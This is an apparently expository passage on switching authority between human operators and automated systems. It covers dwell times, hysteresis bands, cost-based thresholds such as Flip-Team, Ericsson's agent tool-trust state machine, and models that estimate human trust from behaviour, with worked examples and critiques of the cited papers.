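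For controllers A and B, the energy functions 10x² + y² and x² + 10y² give μ = 10 and λ = 2 per second, so the minimum time between switches is 1.15 seconds. This bound is almost exact, since switching every 1.142 seconds still makes the error grow by just under 1 percent with each switch. If two controllers share one energy function, μ is 1 and the formula sets no minimum. *Stability of switched linear hyperbolic systems by Lyapunov techniques (full version)* (2013) reaches the same conclusion from a similar bound for a class of partial differential equations.

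Morse formulated the fixed dwell time in 1996, according to *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022). *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) replaced it with an average. A system may then switch at most N₀ + T/τ times in any interval of length T, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows short bursts of switching. With τ = 3 seconds and N₀ = 4, the limit is 24 switches in a minute.

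Hespanha and Morse proved that an average dwell time long enough to guarantee stability always exists for a bounded, closed set of stable linear systems, and for nonlinear systems with suitable energy functions. The formula ln(μ)/λ follows from their assumptions, though they didn't print it. A designer can't reuse a fixed dwell time as an average, because a value that guarantees stability as a fixed dwell time may not guarantee it as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

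A fixed dwell time can also cause the instability it is meant to prevent. If the wrong controller is in charge, the state of a nonlinear system may grow to infinity before the timer expires. Hespanha and Morse say this is why designers of adaptive controllers for nonlinear systems had mostly used hysteresis instead. They then showed that hysteresis alone can slow switching enough. In their scheme, a supervisor replaces the current controller only when its accumulated error is at least 1 + h times that of the best alternative. With m controllers and past errors that fade at a rate r, the average dwell time is ln(1 + h)/(r·m). For two controllers, h = 1 and r = 0.1 per second, this is 3.5 seconds.

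The supervising program can therefore lower the authority level immediately and still switch slowly on average. Suppose each raise must wait until six seconds after the previous change of level. The robot has only three levels, and in any period it can make at most two more downward moves than upward ones, so limiting raises also limits lowerings. The average time between changes is then at least three seconds, which is enough in the example with μ = 4.

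The guarantee applies only if the robot is stable in each authority level. In manual and shared control, the operator is part of the loop, and nobody can write down an exact energy function for an operator. Autonomous driving may itself be unstable in the steam, in which case staying in that level longer makes things worse.

### Whether a lowering should wait

Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, do delay most lowerings. Working at the telecoms company Ericsson, they designed a trust state machine for software tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks, such as a tool that recommends antenna settings. Each tool has a trust score from 0 to 100. A new tool spends at least seven days in a Learning state and then normally moves to Trusted. The default settings for the main levels are:

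| Level | What the tool may do | Score that triggers a lowering | Minimum stay before a lowering | Requirements for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Everything | Below 70 | None | – |
| Monitored | Everything, under closer monitoring | Below 50 | 24 hours | Score of at least 80 and 14 days without anomalies |
| Restricted | Read only | Below 20 | 4 hours | Score of at least 70 and operator approval |
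| Revoked | Nothing | – | – | Operator approval and a fix for the cause |

The boundary between Trusted and Monitored has a hysteresis band from scores of 70 to 80, and the two lowest levels are latches. A tool can drop only one level at a time, so a Trusted tool takes at least 28 hours to reach Revoked. Sharma and colleagues want the delays to filter out transient faults, such as a brief dip in network performance during planned maintenance, and to give operators time to assess the problem. If the score recovers before the timer expires, the system cancels the drop.

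The objection to this delay is that it also applies to severe faults. If one catastrophic event cuts a trusted tool's score from 80 to 10, the tool drops only to Monitored and can keep changing the network for 24 hours. Agents in the paper's simulation call each tool twice a minute on average, which would add up to 2,880 calls in that time. Other vendors' systems receive a notification at once, and in the paper's running example an agent stops using a faulty tool as soon as the tool becomes Monitored. But Monitored still permits full use, so this protection depends on each agent being stricter than the rule requires.

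Oddly, a critical violation sends a tool straight to Revoked from Learning but not from Trusted. Even an operator who decides to revoke a tool has to wait until its score is below 20 and it has spent four hours in Restricted. The only faster route is to change the thresholds, which overrides the timers but makes the system reassess every tool under the same policy. The inspection robot's unguarded override avoids this problem.

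The score also measures severity poorly. With the default weights, the worst possible reading on any one kind of evidence lowers the score by 30 points. A tool at 100 would fall to 70, which is still too high to trigger even the first reduction in its authority.

Regaining authority is also slow. Sharma and colleagues say mistaken restrictions correct themselves, and full operation resumes at the next clean evaluation, but their transition rules require operator approval and then 14 clean days. The learning period also doubles after each repeated revocation, from 7 days up to 56, but none of the ten transitions leads back to Learning, so it's unclear where the longer period would apply.

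Sharma and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle whether the delays are worthwhile. It used penalties of 10 to 30 points, so it included no catastrophic single event, and it didn't compare different waiting times. They report that the system never revoked a tool whose score was above the restriction threshold, but the rules already forbid automatic revocation unless the score is below 20. Each run lasted 72 hours, so no tool could complete the 14 clean days needed to return to Trusted, and the runs couldn't show whether the 70–80 band prevents oscillation. A separate proof that tools can't skip levels doesn't address what a faulty tool does while it waits.

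A better rule would make the delay depend on the evidence. A slight drift in recommendations from an approved baseline may be a passing fault, so waiting makes sense. A tool that accesses equipment outside its permitted scope should lose write access immediately, because waiting a day can't undo what it did.

Forbidding the system to skip levels does little harm if each step is quick. Suppose the inspection robot enters the steam, its score drops immediately to 0.20, and it needs three low readings for each step down. It passes through shared control and reaches manual in 0.6 seconds, during which it moves 30 centimetres at half a metre a second. If it had just moved up to autonomous under a ten-second dwell time, it could travel five metres on its own before the first step down. Some delay is acceptable on a robot mainly because the operator may need time to take over.

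### A maximum stay

*Human–AI Handovers* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, proposes a timer that limits how long an authority level can last. Its framework, Dynamic Authority Reversal, covers decisions that people and AI systems make together in places such as hospitals and public agencies. The framework has four states: the human leads, the AI leads, they decide jointly, or one of them has halted the process.

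The framework uses a hysteresis band on performance. In its example, the AI takes the lead when it outperforms a baseline by 0.07 on the chosen measure, and loses the lead when its advantage shrinks to 0.03. The advantage also has to last, for instance over 100 consecutive decisions or 24 hours. The risk and ethics triggers have no such waiting period and can halt the process as soon as a limit is crossed. This halt is a latch that stays in force until the parties resolve the problem. The framework therefore delays giving the AI more authority, while Ericsson's state machine also delays taking authority away.

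A "safe-exit timer" limits how long the system can stay in each state. When it expires, a human has to review the situation. The preprint suggests a review every 24 hours for hospital inpatients and at the end of each shift for outpatient clinics. Wide bands let the inspection robot stay autonomous indefinitely with an estimate of 0.60, but a 30-minute limit would at least bring the operator back to check. With shorter limits, operators catch problems sooner but spend more time on reviews. The preprint doesn't specify what the system should do if nobody responds.

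*Human–AI Handovers* reports no test of the bands or the timers. Its main example is an illustration in which an AI that outperforms radiologists by 8 percent over 500 cases may record diagnoses unless a radiologist objects within 60 seconds. The preprint predicts that wider bands will reduce rapid switching but, beyond some width, will delay changes that should happen. Simulation can check much of that, as the calculations for the inspection robot suggest. The preprint also predicts that safe-exit timers will make people more willing to let an AI lead and less likely to miss its errors, without slowing the work. Testing these claims about human behaviour will take experiments with real operators.

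## Setting the thresholds from the cost of switching

So far the inspection robot's thresholds have been arbitrary numbers, but a designer who can assign a cost to each change of authority can calculate them. The calculation also justifies hysteresis even when there is no noise. If a change has a cost, the optimal policy keeps the present level until another is better by more than that cost.

In economics, *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) derives this result for a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk. Suppose the firm spends 10 a year to make one unit, pays 20 to enter and 10 to leave, and faces an interest rate of 5 percent. It enters only at some price above 11, which is the running cost plus the interest on the entry cost. It leaves only at some price below 9.5, which is the running cost minus the interest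 on the exit cost. Between the two trigger prices, the firm keeps its current state, whether idle or active.

Both triggers lie beyond these figures because the price may soon reverse, which makes waiting valuable. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) uses this to explain why firms tolerate long periods of operating losses before they close. In his 1989 calculations, even small entry and exit costs produced significant hysteresis, so a low switching cost doesn't necessarily mean a narrow band.

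### The cost of each choice

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* applies similar reasoning to traded control. Its method, Flip-Team, treats the human and the machine as a team that minimises the sum of the cost of running the system and a cost for each attempt to change who is in control. The human's cost per attempt, h, includes the effort of refocusing attention. In the paper's main example, h is 0.3 and the machine's cost per attempt, a, is 0.2.

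In the model, the system's state is an error, such as the distance from a target altitude, and every cost is proportional to the square of that error. When there is only one error, its square cancels out of every comparison, so the thresholds do not depend on the error's size. Let Δ be the extra cost of machine control, meaning the expected future cost if the machine is in control at the next step minus the expected future cost if the human is. Both include the cost of any later switches.

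When the human is in control, a handover requires both parties to act, which costs h + a = 0.5. The human therefore hands over only if the cost of machine control is lower by more than 0.5, or Δ < −0.5.

When the machine is in control, the human can take over with its agreement, again at a cost of 0.5, or try to override it at a cost of 0.3. Unlike the inspection robot's override, this one can fail. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), which contains the full proof, defines p as the probability that an attempted override succeeds and gives interface delays as one cause of failure. The table shows the cost of each choice, measured from the future cost of human control.

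| Extra cost of machine control (Δ) | Machine keeps control | Override, p = 0.7 | Override, p = 0.3 | Agreed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.50 |

The override columns use the formula (1 − p)·Δ + h, because the human incurs h whether or not the override works, and the machine stays in control with probability 1 − p. Overriding is better than leaving the machine in control when Δ is more than h/p, which is about 0.43 for p = 0.7 and h = 0.3. We divide by p because an override that works 70 percent of the time takes 1.43 attempts on average, and each attempt adds 0.3. When Δ is above a/(1 − p), or about 0.67, the agreed handoff is better than the override, because the expected loss from a failed override is then larger than the machine's switching cost,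 a.

Control therefore passes to the machine at Δ = −0.5 and back to the human at Δ = 0.43. The hysteresis band between these thresholds is 0.93 wide and follows from the switching charges. Halving both charges halves the band. As the charges approach zero, both thresholds converge to Δ = 0, and the model's penalty for chattering disappears.

To apply this to the inspection robot, a designer must know how Δ depends on the trust estimate. Suppose Δ falls linearly as the estimate rises, and treat shared control as the human mode. The robot's thresholds of 0.70 and 0.55 then match the costs above if the two modes are equally good at an estimate of 0.62 and each further 0.01 is worth about 0.06 in cost. If switching cost half as much, the right thresholds would be about 0.66 and 0.58. Flip-Team assumes the system knows its state exactly, so a real robot would also need a margin for noise.

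### When overrides usually fail

An override is worth attempting only if Δ lies between h/p and a/(1 − p). This range exists only if p is at least

p* = h/(h + a) = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6

At p = 0.6, both limits equal 0.5, which is also the cost of an agreed handoff. When p is below 0.6, an override never has the lowest cost, because whenever it costs less than leaving the machine in control, an agreed handoff costs even less. The last row of the table shows this for p = 0.3.

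The switching rule printed in Theorem 1 of *Principled Authority Switching* is wrong when p is below p*. It keeps the machine in control whenever Δ is less than h/p, which is 1.0 when p = 0.3. Comparing the costs directly shows that control should be handed off as soon as Δ exceeds h + a = 0.5. At Δ = 0.8, the printed rule leaves the machine in control at a cost of 0.80, when an agreed handoff costs 0.50. As p approaches zero, the printed threshold grows without limit, even though p has no effect on an agreed handoff. The correct threshold for returning control to the human is the smaller of h/p and h + a. The two rules agree when p is 0.6 or more.

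The mistake arises because the proof in *Flip-Team* never compares keeping the machine in control with an agreed handoff. It only compares each of these options with overriding the machine. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier version of the work, hints at the problem. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither party can do better by changing only its own, and warns that leaving control where it is may be an inferior equilibrium.

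At Δ = 0.8 and p = 0.3, the cost rises by 0.06 if only the human acts and by 0.20 if only the machine acts, but falls by 0.30 if both act. Neither party has a reason to act alone, but the team should act. The 2026 papers describe the same rule as optimal for the team, which is a stronger claim and is false in this case.

Anyone programming the rule from *Flip Co-op* should also avoid its Corollary 1, the version for linear systems. The corollary defines the cost difference as human minus machine instead of machine minus human. It reverses the inequalities for leaving machine control to match, but leaves the thresholds positive when they should become negative. As written, it returns control to the human even when the two are equally good. The general theorem in the same paper has the correct signs.

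### A simulated quadrotor

*Principled Authority Switching* tests Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to descend to a target altitude. Each run has 30 steps of a tenth of a second. The human is also simulated, as a controller that corrects errors quickly but at a high cost, while the machine's controller is slower and cheaper. A comparison strategy uses a single threshold, giving control to the human when the combined error in altitude and speed exceeds 1.0 and to the machine when it is lower. These are the averages over 1,000 runs with random starting states:

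| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Single error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team has about 6 percent lower cost than permanent human control and 11 percent lower cost than permanent machine control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 percent, which contradicts its results.

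The single-threshold rule did worse than never switching. It switched less than once per run, about half as often as Flip-Team, so the problem must have been badly timed switches rather than chattering. The structure of the model helps explain the bad timing. Doubling the errors in altitude and speed quadruples every cost, including the cost of switching, so the lowest-cost choice stays the same. The size of the error therefore has no bearing on who should be in control in this model, but the rule relied on it.

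A real switching cost probably doesn't fall to zero as the drone nears its target. If a handoff cost a fixed 0.5 and Δ were 0.8 per unit of squared error, taking over would reduce the total cost only when the error exceeded 0.79, so an error threshold would be a sensible rule. The simulation also didn't include a rule with two thresholds, so it gives no evidence that calculated thresholds work better than well-chosen manual ones.

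Flip-Team also had large advantages in the test. It was given p and every cost in advance, and its score was the same total it was designed to minimise. The simulated human took over instantly, which matters when a three-second run contains almost two switches.

The simulation also may not have followed the published theory. The simulated p was 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight. Under the paper's threshold of 0.6, the human should attempt no overrides in the first nine steps, yet the paper describes continuous attempts early in the run.

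A reader can check the simpler example in *Flip-Team* by hand. It has one error, 40 steps, h = 0.35 and a = 0.2, so p* is about 0.64. Banik and Hovakimyan report that overrides become worthwhile at around p = 0.68, and that overriding is the best choice in 32 of the 40 steps at p = 0.9. Picking the lowest-cost option at every step gives almost the same result, with overrides in 31 steps at p = 0.9, but it doesn't reproduce the alternating policy they describe at p = 0.55. If the machine is in control, the lowest-cost choice is an agreed handoff at any of the first 30 steps and no change in the last ten, when too little time remains to make up for the cost of switching.

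In the same paper's lane-keeping test, Flip-Team reduced the worst-case cost by 19 percent compared with permanent machine control, but by only about 1 percent compared with permanent human control. The test used p = 0.6 with a p* of 0.67, which is in the range where the printed rule keeps the machine in control for too long. The error was small there because the printed threshold is only 11 percent too high.

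### What a designer would have to measure

The thresholds depend on p, which the three papers define differently. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempted override works, while *Principled Authority Switching* defines it as the override propensity, the likelihood that the human chooses to override at all. Both papers use the same cost formula, which includes a cost to the human for every attempt, so it is consistent only with p as the chance of success. If p were the chance that the human acts, and the human incurred the cost h only after acting, p would cancel out and the threshold would be 0.3 whatever the value of p.

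The difference matters because *Principled Authority Switching* proposes to estimate p by counting how often the human overrides the machine when the machine hasn't asked for a handoff. Suppose an override button always works and the operator presses it on 5 percent of these occasions. The estimate is 0.05, so the printed threshold is 0.3/0.05 = 6, twenty times the correct value of 0.3. The operator may have pressed the button so rarely only because the machine was driving well. A designer could measure the chance of success without a theory of the operator's behaviour by testing the button and the radio link.

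The same confusion affects the paper's advice to designers. The paper suggests that a p consistently above the threshold may mean that the human intervenes too often and should learn to trust the machine more. But if p is the chance that an override succeeds, a high value only means that the override is likely to work.

*Flip Co-op* treats p as the human's intent and states that nobody can measure it directly. Banik and Hovakimyan suspect that p falls below 1 because the human and the machine have different goals. They therefore offer another version of the model, in which each party has its own costs and p is 1. When the human is in control, this version requires both parties to assign the same value to Δ, but a human and a machine with different goals are quite likely to disagree about that value.

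Designers also need values for h and a in the same units as the control errors. Few will know how many metres of altitude error are as bad as one interruption to an operator, and the answer makes a large difference. If the true value of h is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the correct band widens from 0.93 to 1.6. The critical probability also rises to 0.75, so an override that works 70 percent of the time is no longer worth attempting.

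Learning from experience could replace some of these figures. *Shared Autonomy*, a demonstration abstract by Banik and Hovakimyan, describes a version of Flip-Team that trains neural networks to predict the future cost under each party's control. Authority passes to the human when the predicted cost under machine control exceeds that under human control by more than the switching penalty. The abstract reports that early results beat fixed authority, but gives no numbers.

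*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* presents an algorithm that needs no prior model of how each agent behaves or how the environment responds. It keeps a range of plausible values for both and narrows the ranges as it gathers data. Its total extra loss relative to the best switching policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average extra loss per step shrinks toward zero. Teams in similar environments can learn faster by pooling what they learn about those environments. Because the guarantee covers the long run and most poor switches come early, a designer would want the inspection robot to make them in simulation before it enters a real plant.

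## Estimating trust from behaviour

Even carefully calculated thresholds are only as good as the trust estimate that the supervising program compares with them. No sensor measures human trust directly, so researchers usually ask people to rate their trust, then look for a model that predicts the ratings from what a machine can observe, such as its own failures or the operator's commands. The operator score and the machine score are easier to check, because a program can compare a person's steering or a robot's position with what it should have been.

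### Trust, self-confidence and inertia

Much of this work goes back to two papers by John Lee and Neville Moray. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) summarise Lee and Moray's 1992 model as calculating present trust from previous trust, task performance and automation failures.

Lee and Moray's 1994 paper added the operator's self-confidence. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control. If two operators both rate their trust at 0.6, the one with a self-confidence of 0.4 is likely to hand over, and the one with 0.8 is likely to keep driving. Operators also tended to stay with whichever kind of control they were already using. Because of this inertia, people's use of a machine can show hysteresis even if its designer hasn't added a hysteresis band.

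### A tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang's own model treats human trust as a running tally of good and bad experiences. It uses a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 that has two parameters, α and β. The predicted trust is its mean:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values represent what the person believed beforehand. In the example below, α starts at 12 and β at 8, with w_s = 2 and w_f = 5. The starting values are assumed, and the weights have the same ratio as in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations.

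| Outcome | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Success | 14 | 8 | 0.64 |
| Success | 16 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 16 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Success | 18 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Four more successes | 26 | 13 | 0.67 |

It takes five successes to make up for one failure. In general, the number is (w_f/w_s)·(α/β), where α and β are their values before the failure, so the number rises with trust. At a predicted trust of 0.90, it would take 23 successes.

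If the machine succeeds with probability r, predicted trust also settles over time, approaching r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f). With these weights, that is 0.78 for a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time and 0.62 for one that succeeds 80 percent. Someone who fits the model will trust the machine less than its success rate warrants, however long they watch it.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while an imperfect detector warned them of threats in the drones' images. The detector was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started with the weights that fitted the other 38 people and adjusted them to that person's reports. The root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.072 on a scale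 from 0 to 1. They report that this was significantly lower than the errors of Lee and Moray's model and OPTIMo, a Bayesian model from 2015.

For the inspection robot, an error of 0.072 would be about half the width of each hysteresis band and more than twice the 0.03 assumed in the noise calculation. If the model's estimates are wrong for a particular person, the error probably persists between readings, so a filter would not remove it.

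The model also fits some people better than others. Guo and Yang found three types: Bayesian decision makers, whose trust changes roughly as the tally predicts; oscillators, whose trust swings widely; and disbelievers, whose trust stays very low. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who used a less accurate detector (right 62 to 70 percent of the time). Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. A decision tree based on personality and attitudes, such as neuroticism and expectations of the technology, assigned 70 percent of people to the right type, so a system that used it to choose a trust model would start with the wrong one for the other 30 percent.

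*TIP* (2023), a trust model for teams of several people and robots, uses the same tally but also adjusts it using teammates' opinions of a robot. It assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

### Inferring trust from what people do

Guo and Yang's tally can estimate trust from the machine's performance record alone. OPTIMo, by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, also uses the person's responses. It treats trust as a hidden variable and uses a separate model for each person.

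*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses a related method in which hidden trust is either high or low, and the person either accepts or rejects the machine's advice. Suppose, for illustration, that people with high trust accept 90 percent of recommendations and people with low trust accept 40 percent. If the program starts with a 50 percent probability that trust is high, one acceptance raises it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or 69 percent. One rejection lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 14 percent. A rejection is stronger evidence here because people with high trust rarely reject advice.

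The full model also lets trust change between recommendations, depending on whether the last one was right and how much information the display gave. It uses response time to estimate workload separately. Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only acceptance and workload affects only response time. This assumption greatly reduces the data they need, but it may not be true of a busy operator who accepts advice to save effort.

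The program may have even less to observe when the operator controls a robot remotely. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, infer trust only from who sent which command and when. Their model gives each kind of command an average rate that depends on trust, so a period without commands is also evidence about trust.

Suppose an operator with low trust sends one command a minute on average, and an operator with high trust sends one every four minutes. The probability of two minutes without a command is 14 percent for the first and 61 percent for the second. Two minutes without a command would therefore raise the estimated probability of high trust from 50 to 82 percent. The estimate would rise by the same amount if the operator had left the room, unless the model included that possibility.

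Li and Zhang keep the whole probability distribution for trust, so a cautious designer can use its low end instead of its mean. Beta distributions with α = 12 and β = 8 and with α = 120 and β = 80 both have a mean of 0.60, but trust has a 95 percent chance of exceeding about 0.42 under the first and about 0.54 under the second.

### From trust to reliance

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, predict both what drivers feel and when they switch the automation on or off. Their model tracks trust, perceived risk and mental workload. It updates trust once a second with the formula

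T(next) = a·T(now) + b·d + c

where d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload have formulas of the same form with their own values of a, b and c. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above one threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third. Nine coefficients and three thresholds make 12 parameters, which Jeevanandam and Jain fit separately for each driver.

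The coefficient a determines how much of the present value carries over. If a is 0.98, for example, half the effect of a disturbance remains after 34 seconds. The fitted values of a for trust were close to 1. Trust typically changed the slowest of the three, and perceived risk changed the fastest.

Sixteen people drove a set route in a simulator and could switch the automation on or off at any time. They rated all three quantities at intersections, while the simulation was paused. The automation never made an error, but the drivers didn't know in advance that it wouldn't. The fitted models still show trust falling, on average, in construction zones. A machine score based on errors would have stayed constant, so trust and such a score can diverge even when the machine works perfectly.

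When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each whole drive, the typical error was at most 0.1 on all three ratings for nine of the 16 drivers. For 13 drivers, the model correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the time whether the automation was on. For the seven drivers who met both standards, Jeevanandam and Jain refitted the model to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second half.

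| Driver | Trust error, whole drive | Trust error, unseen half | Reliance correct, whole drive | Reliance correct, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 91% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 84% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 89% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 87% | 67% |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 84% | 36% |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 89% | 88% |

The model did best on driver 6, the only one whose errors for trust, perceived risk and workload all stayed below 0.1 in the unseen second half. It predicted all three of driver 3's takeovers in that half from only seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving. It did worse than chance for drivers 1 and 12. The seven drivers in this test were those whose whole trips, including the second half, the model already described well, so the results for a new driver would probably be worse.

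An accuracy of 80 percent can also be easy to reach. For four of the 16 drivers, the model fitted to the whole drive never predicts a change in reliance, yet for three of those four it is right 90, 100 and 100 percent of the time. The behaviour of a driver who leaves the automation on throughout is easy to predict, but it provides no evidence about what makes people switch.

Jeevanandam and Jain argue that a trust value means little without the person's threshold for using the automation. A driver with a predicted trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 will use it, while one with a trust of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7 may not. If the inspection robot's estimate measured human trust, a value of 0.70 could therefore mean different things for different operators.

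The model has only one threshold for each quantity, so it leaves out the inertia that Lee and Moray found. It would therefore predict chattering in a driver whose trust hovered around the threshold, unless risk or workload already favoured the automation.

### Whether human trust has hysteresis

Slow changes in trust aren't enough to show hysteresis. Suppose one operator's robot drops from 95 to 80 percent reliability, while another's improves from 60 to 80 percent. The first operator will trust their robot more for a while because trust takes time to change. If the two operators' trust levels still differ after both levels have stopped changing, their trust has hysteresis.

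Guo and Yang's tally can't produce a lasting difference of this kind. With enough experience at 80 percent reliability, both operators end up at the same trust value. In Jeevanandam and Jain's model, trust also settles at the same value from any starting point if conditions stay constant and the drift is stable. A good fit to either model therefore isn't evidence of lasting hysteresis.

Researchers have better evidence that trust rises and falls at different speeds. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The model has six modes. The two main ones cover poor and good performance, and the other four only keep trust between 0 and 100 percent.

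The paper sorted people into three groups according to how much of their trust carried over from one step to the next in each of the two main modes:

| Group | Share of participants | Fitted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Similar speeds in both modes |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | About four times as fast during poor performance |
| Optimistic | 8.1% | About seven times as fast during good performance |

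The speed ratios can be calculated from the published coefficients. Even in the ambivalent group, trust did not respond fully symmetrically, since the immediate effect of the same change in performance was almost three times as large when performance was poor.

The pessimistic group's coefficients are harder to explain. The coefficient for performance is negative in both modes, so within each mode better performance lowers trust. The difference in speed may be real, but the model doesn't convincingly show what these people were responding to.

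The paper fitted the models to each person's first session, tested them on the second, and compared the largest error for any person under each model. Individual models beat a single model for everyone, and the pessimistic and optimistic group models beat the individual ones, which the paper attributes to individual models overfitting the first session. Group size may also have helped. The shares correspond to groups of 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, and the largest error among four people is likely to be smaller than the largest among 49 even if the model is no better.

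Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, found that trust fell after failures. They analysed questionnaires from 50 people who each completed four drives in a simulator. In every drive, the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, with or without a warning to the driver. Before the drives, 74 percent agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle; afterwards, 28 percent did. Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. The study had no comparison group that saw only good driving, and it did not include a period of reliable driving after the failures, so it could not measure how quickly trust recovers.

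Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that human trust follows a full hysteresis cycle. They borrow the idea from magnetism, where iron stays magnetised after the applied field weakens. In their cycle, met expectations raise trust along one curve and unmet expectations lower it along a steeper one. Calibrated trust, which matches the machine's real ability, is at the top, and mistrust is at the bottom. The longer a person stays at either end, the more contrary experience it takes to move them. First impressions are irreversible, since neither curve returns to the starting point.

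Unrein and colleagues offer a conceptual proposal without data of their own. They support the idea of growing resistance with an earlier finding by Munjal Desai and colleagues that errors at the start of an interaction damage trust more than errors after long use. But the ordinary tally also predicts this. With the weights used earlier, a failure at the start lowers trust from 0.60 to 0.48, while a failure after 90 successes and 10 failures lowers it only from 0.77 to 0.75. An experiment could separate the two explanations by bringing people to the same reliability from above and below, then waiting for their trust to settle, but none of the experiments described here did this.

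### Scoring the operator

In *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016) gave the machine an estimate of how much to trust its operator. People used a joystick to steer a load, hanging from a simulated crane, through a maze. The joystick set the path for the load, and an automatic controller moved the crane to keep the load on that path. Because the load swings, sudden joystick movements produce paths that the controller can't follow.

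After each trial, the program calculated the Fréchet distance between the requested path and the load's actual path. This is the length of the shortest leash that could connect two people while each walks one of the paths from start to finish without turning back. A small distance meant that the operator had given the controller a path it could follow.

The resulting operator score ranged from 0.1 to 1. It multiplied the speed of the operator's joystick commands and set a filter that removed rapid movements. At a score of 1, the filter passed movements up to 3 cycles a second. At 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 0.46 cycles a second, and the commanded speed is halved. Operators whose paths were smoother therefore had more direct control.

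Broad and colleagues recruited 22 people and removed two who had misunderstood the task. One group kept the score from the initial training, and the other group's score changed after every trial. Both groups did five trials at each of three levels of difficulty. They measured success by how hard the automatic controller had to work.

Controller effort fell in both groups as people practised. The adaptive group needed significantly less effort than the fixed group in the hardest mazes, but not in the easy or medium ones. Within the adaptive group, effort fell both for the seven people whose scores rose and for the three whose scores fell, which suggests that the benefit didn't come only from slowing people down. But three people is a very small sample, and the experiment didn't assess whether they finished faster or hit fewer walls. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and slowing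 an operator's commands can make the task take longer.

The printed update rule can't be complete. It adds a learning rate multiplied by a probability to the previous score. Since a probability is never negative, a fixed learning rate could move the score in only one direction, but in the experiment the score both rose and fell. Anyone reproducing the method would need another rule for the direction of the change.

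A score updated only after each trial suits a skill that develops slowly, but it would not show that an operator had looked away for ten seconds. Measuring attention requires evidence that arrives faster, such as response times.

### Scoring the machine

A designer can build a machine score from the same tally by weighting successes and failures equally, so that the score follows the actual success rate. If α and β both start at 1, nine successes in ten tasks give a score of 10/12 = 0.83. Under the resulting distribution, the true rate lies between 0.59 and 0.98 with 95 percent probability. Ten tasks are therefore too few to establish whether the inspection robot's reliability is above the raising threshold of 0.70. After 90 successes in 100 tasks, the range is about a third as wide.

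A long record makes the score slow to respond. After those 100 tasks, the robot would have to fail 64 times in a row before its score reached 0.55. The designer can make old results count less by multiplying α and β by 0.95 before adding each new outcome. A robot with a long record of 90 percent success would then reach 0.55 after ten failures in a row. However, the score would be based on roughly the last 20 tasks, so its random error would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with the 0.03 assumed earlier.

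An error rate also depends on the machine's environment. Chung and Yang's detector caught 80 percent of threats and raised false alarms at 40 percent of safe sites in every version of the experiment, but it was right 62 percent of the time when one site in ten contained a threat and 70 percent when half did. In the first case, a single score of 0.62 describes neither signal well, because only 8 of the detector's 44 alarms were real, while 54 of its 56 all-clear signals were correct.

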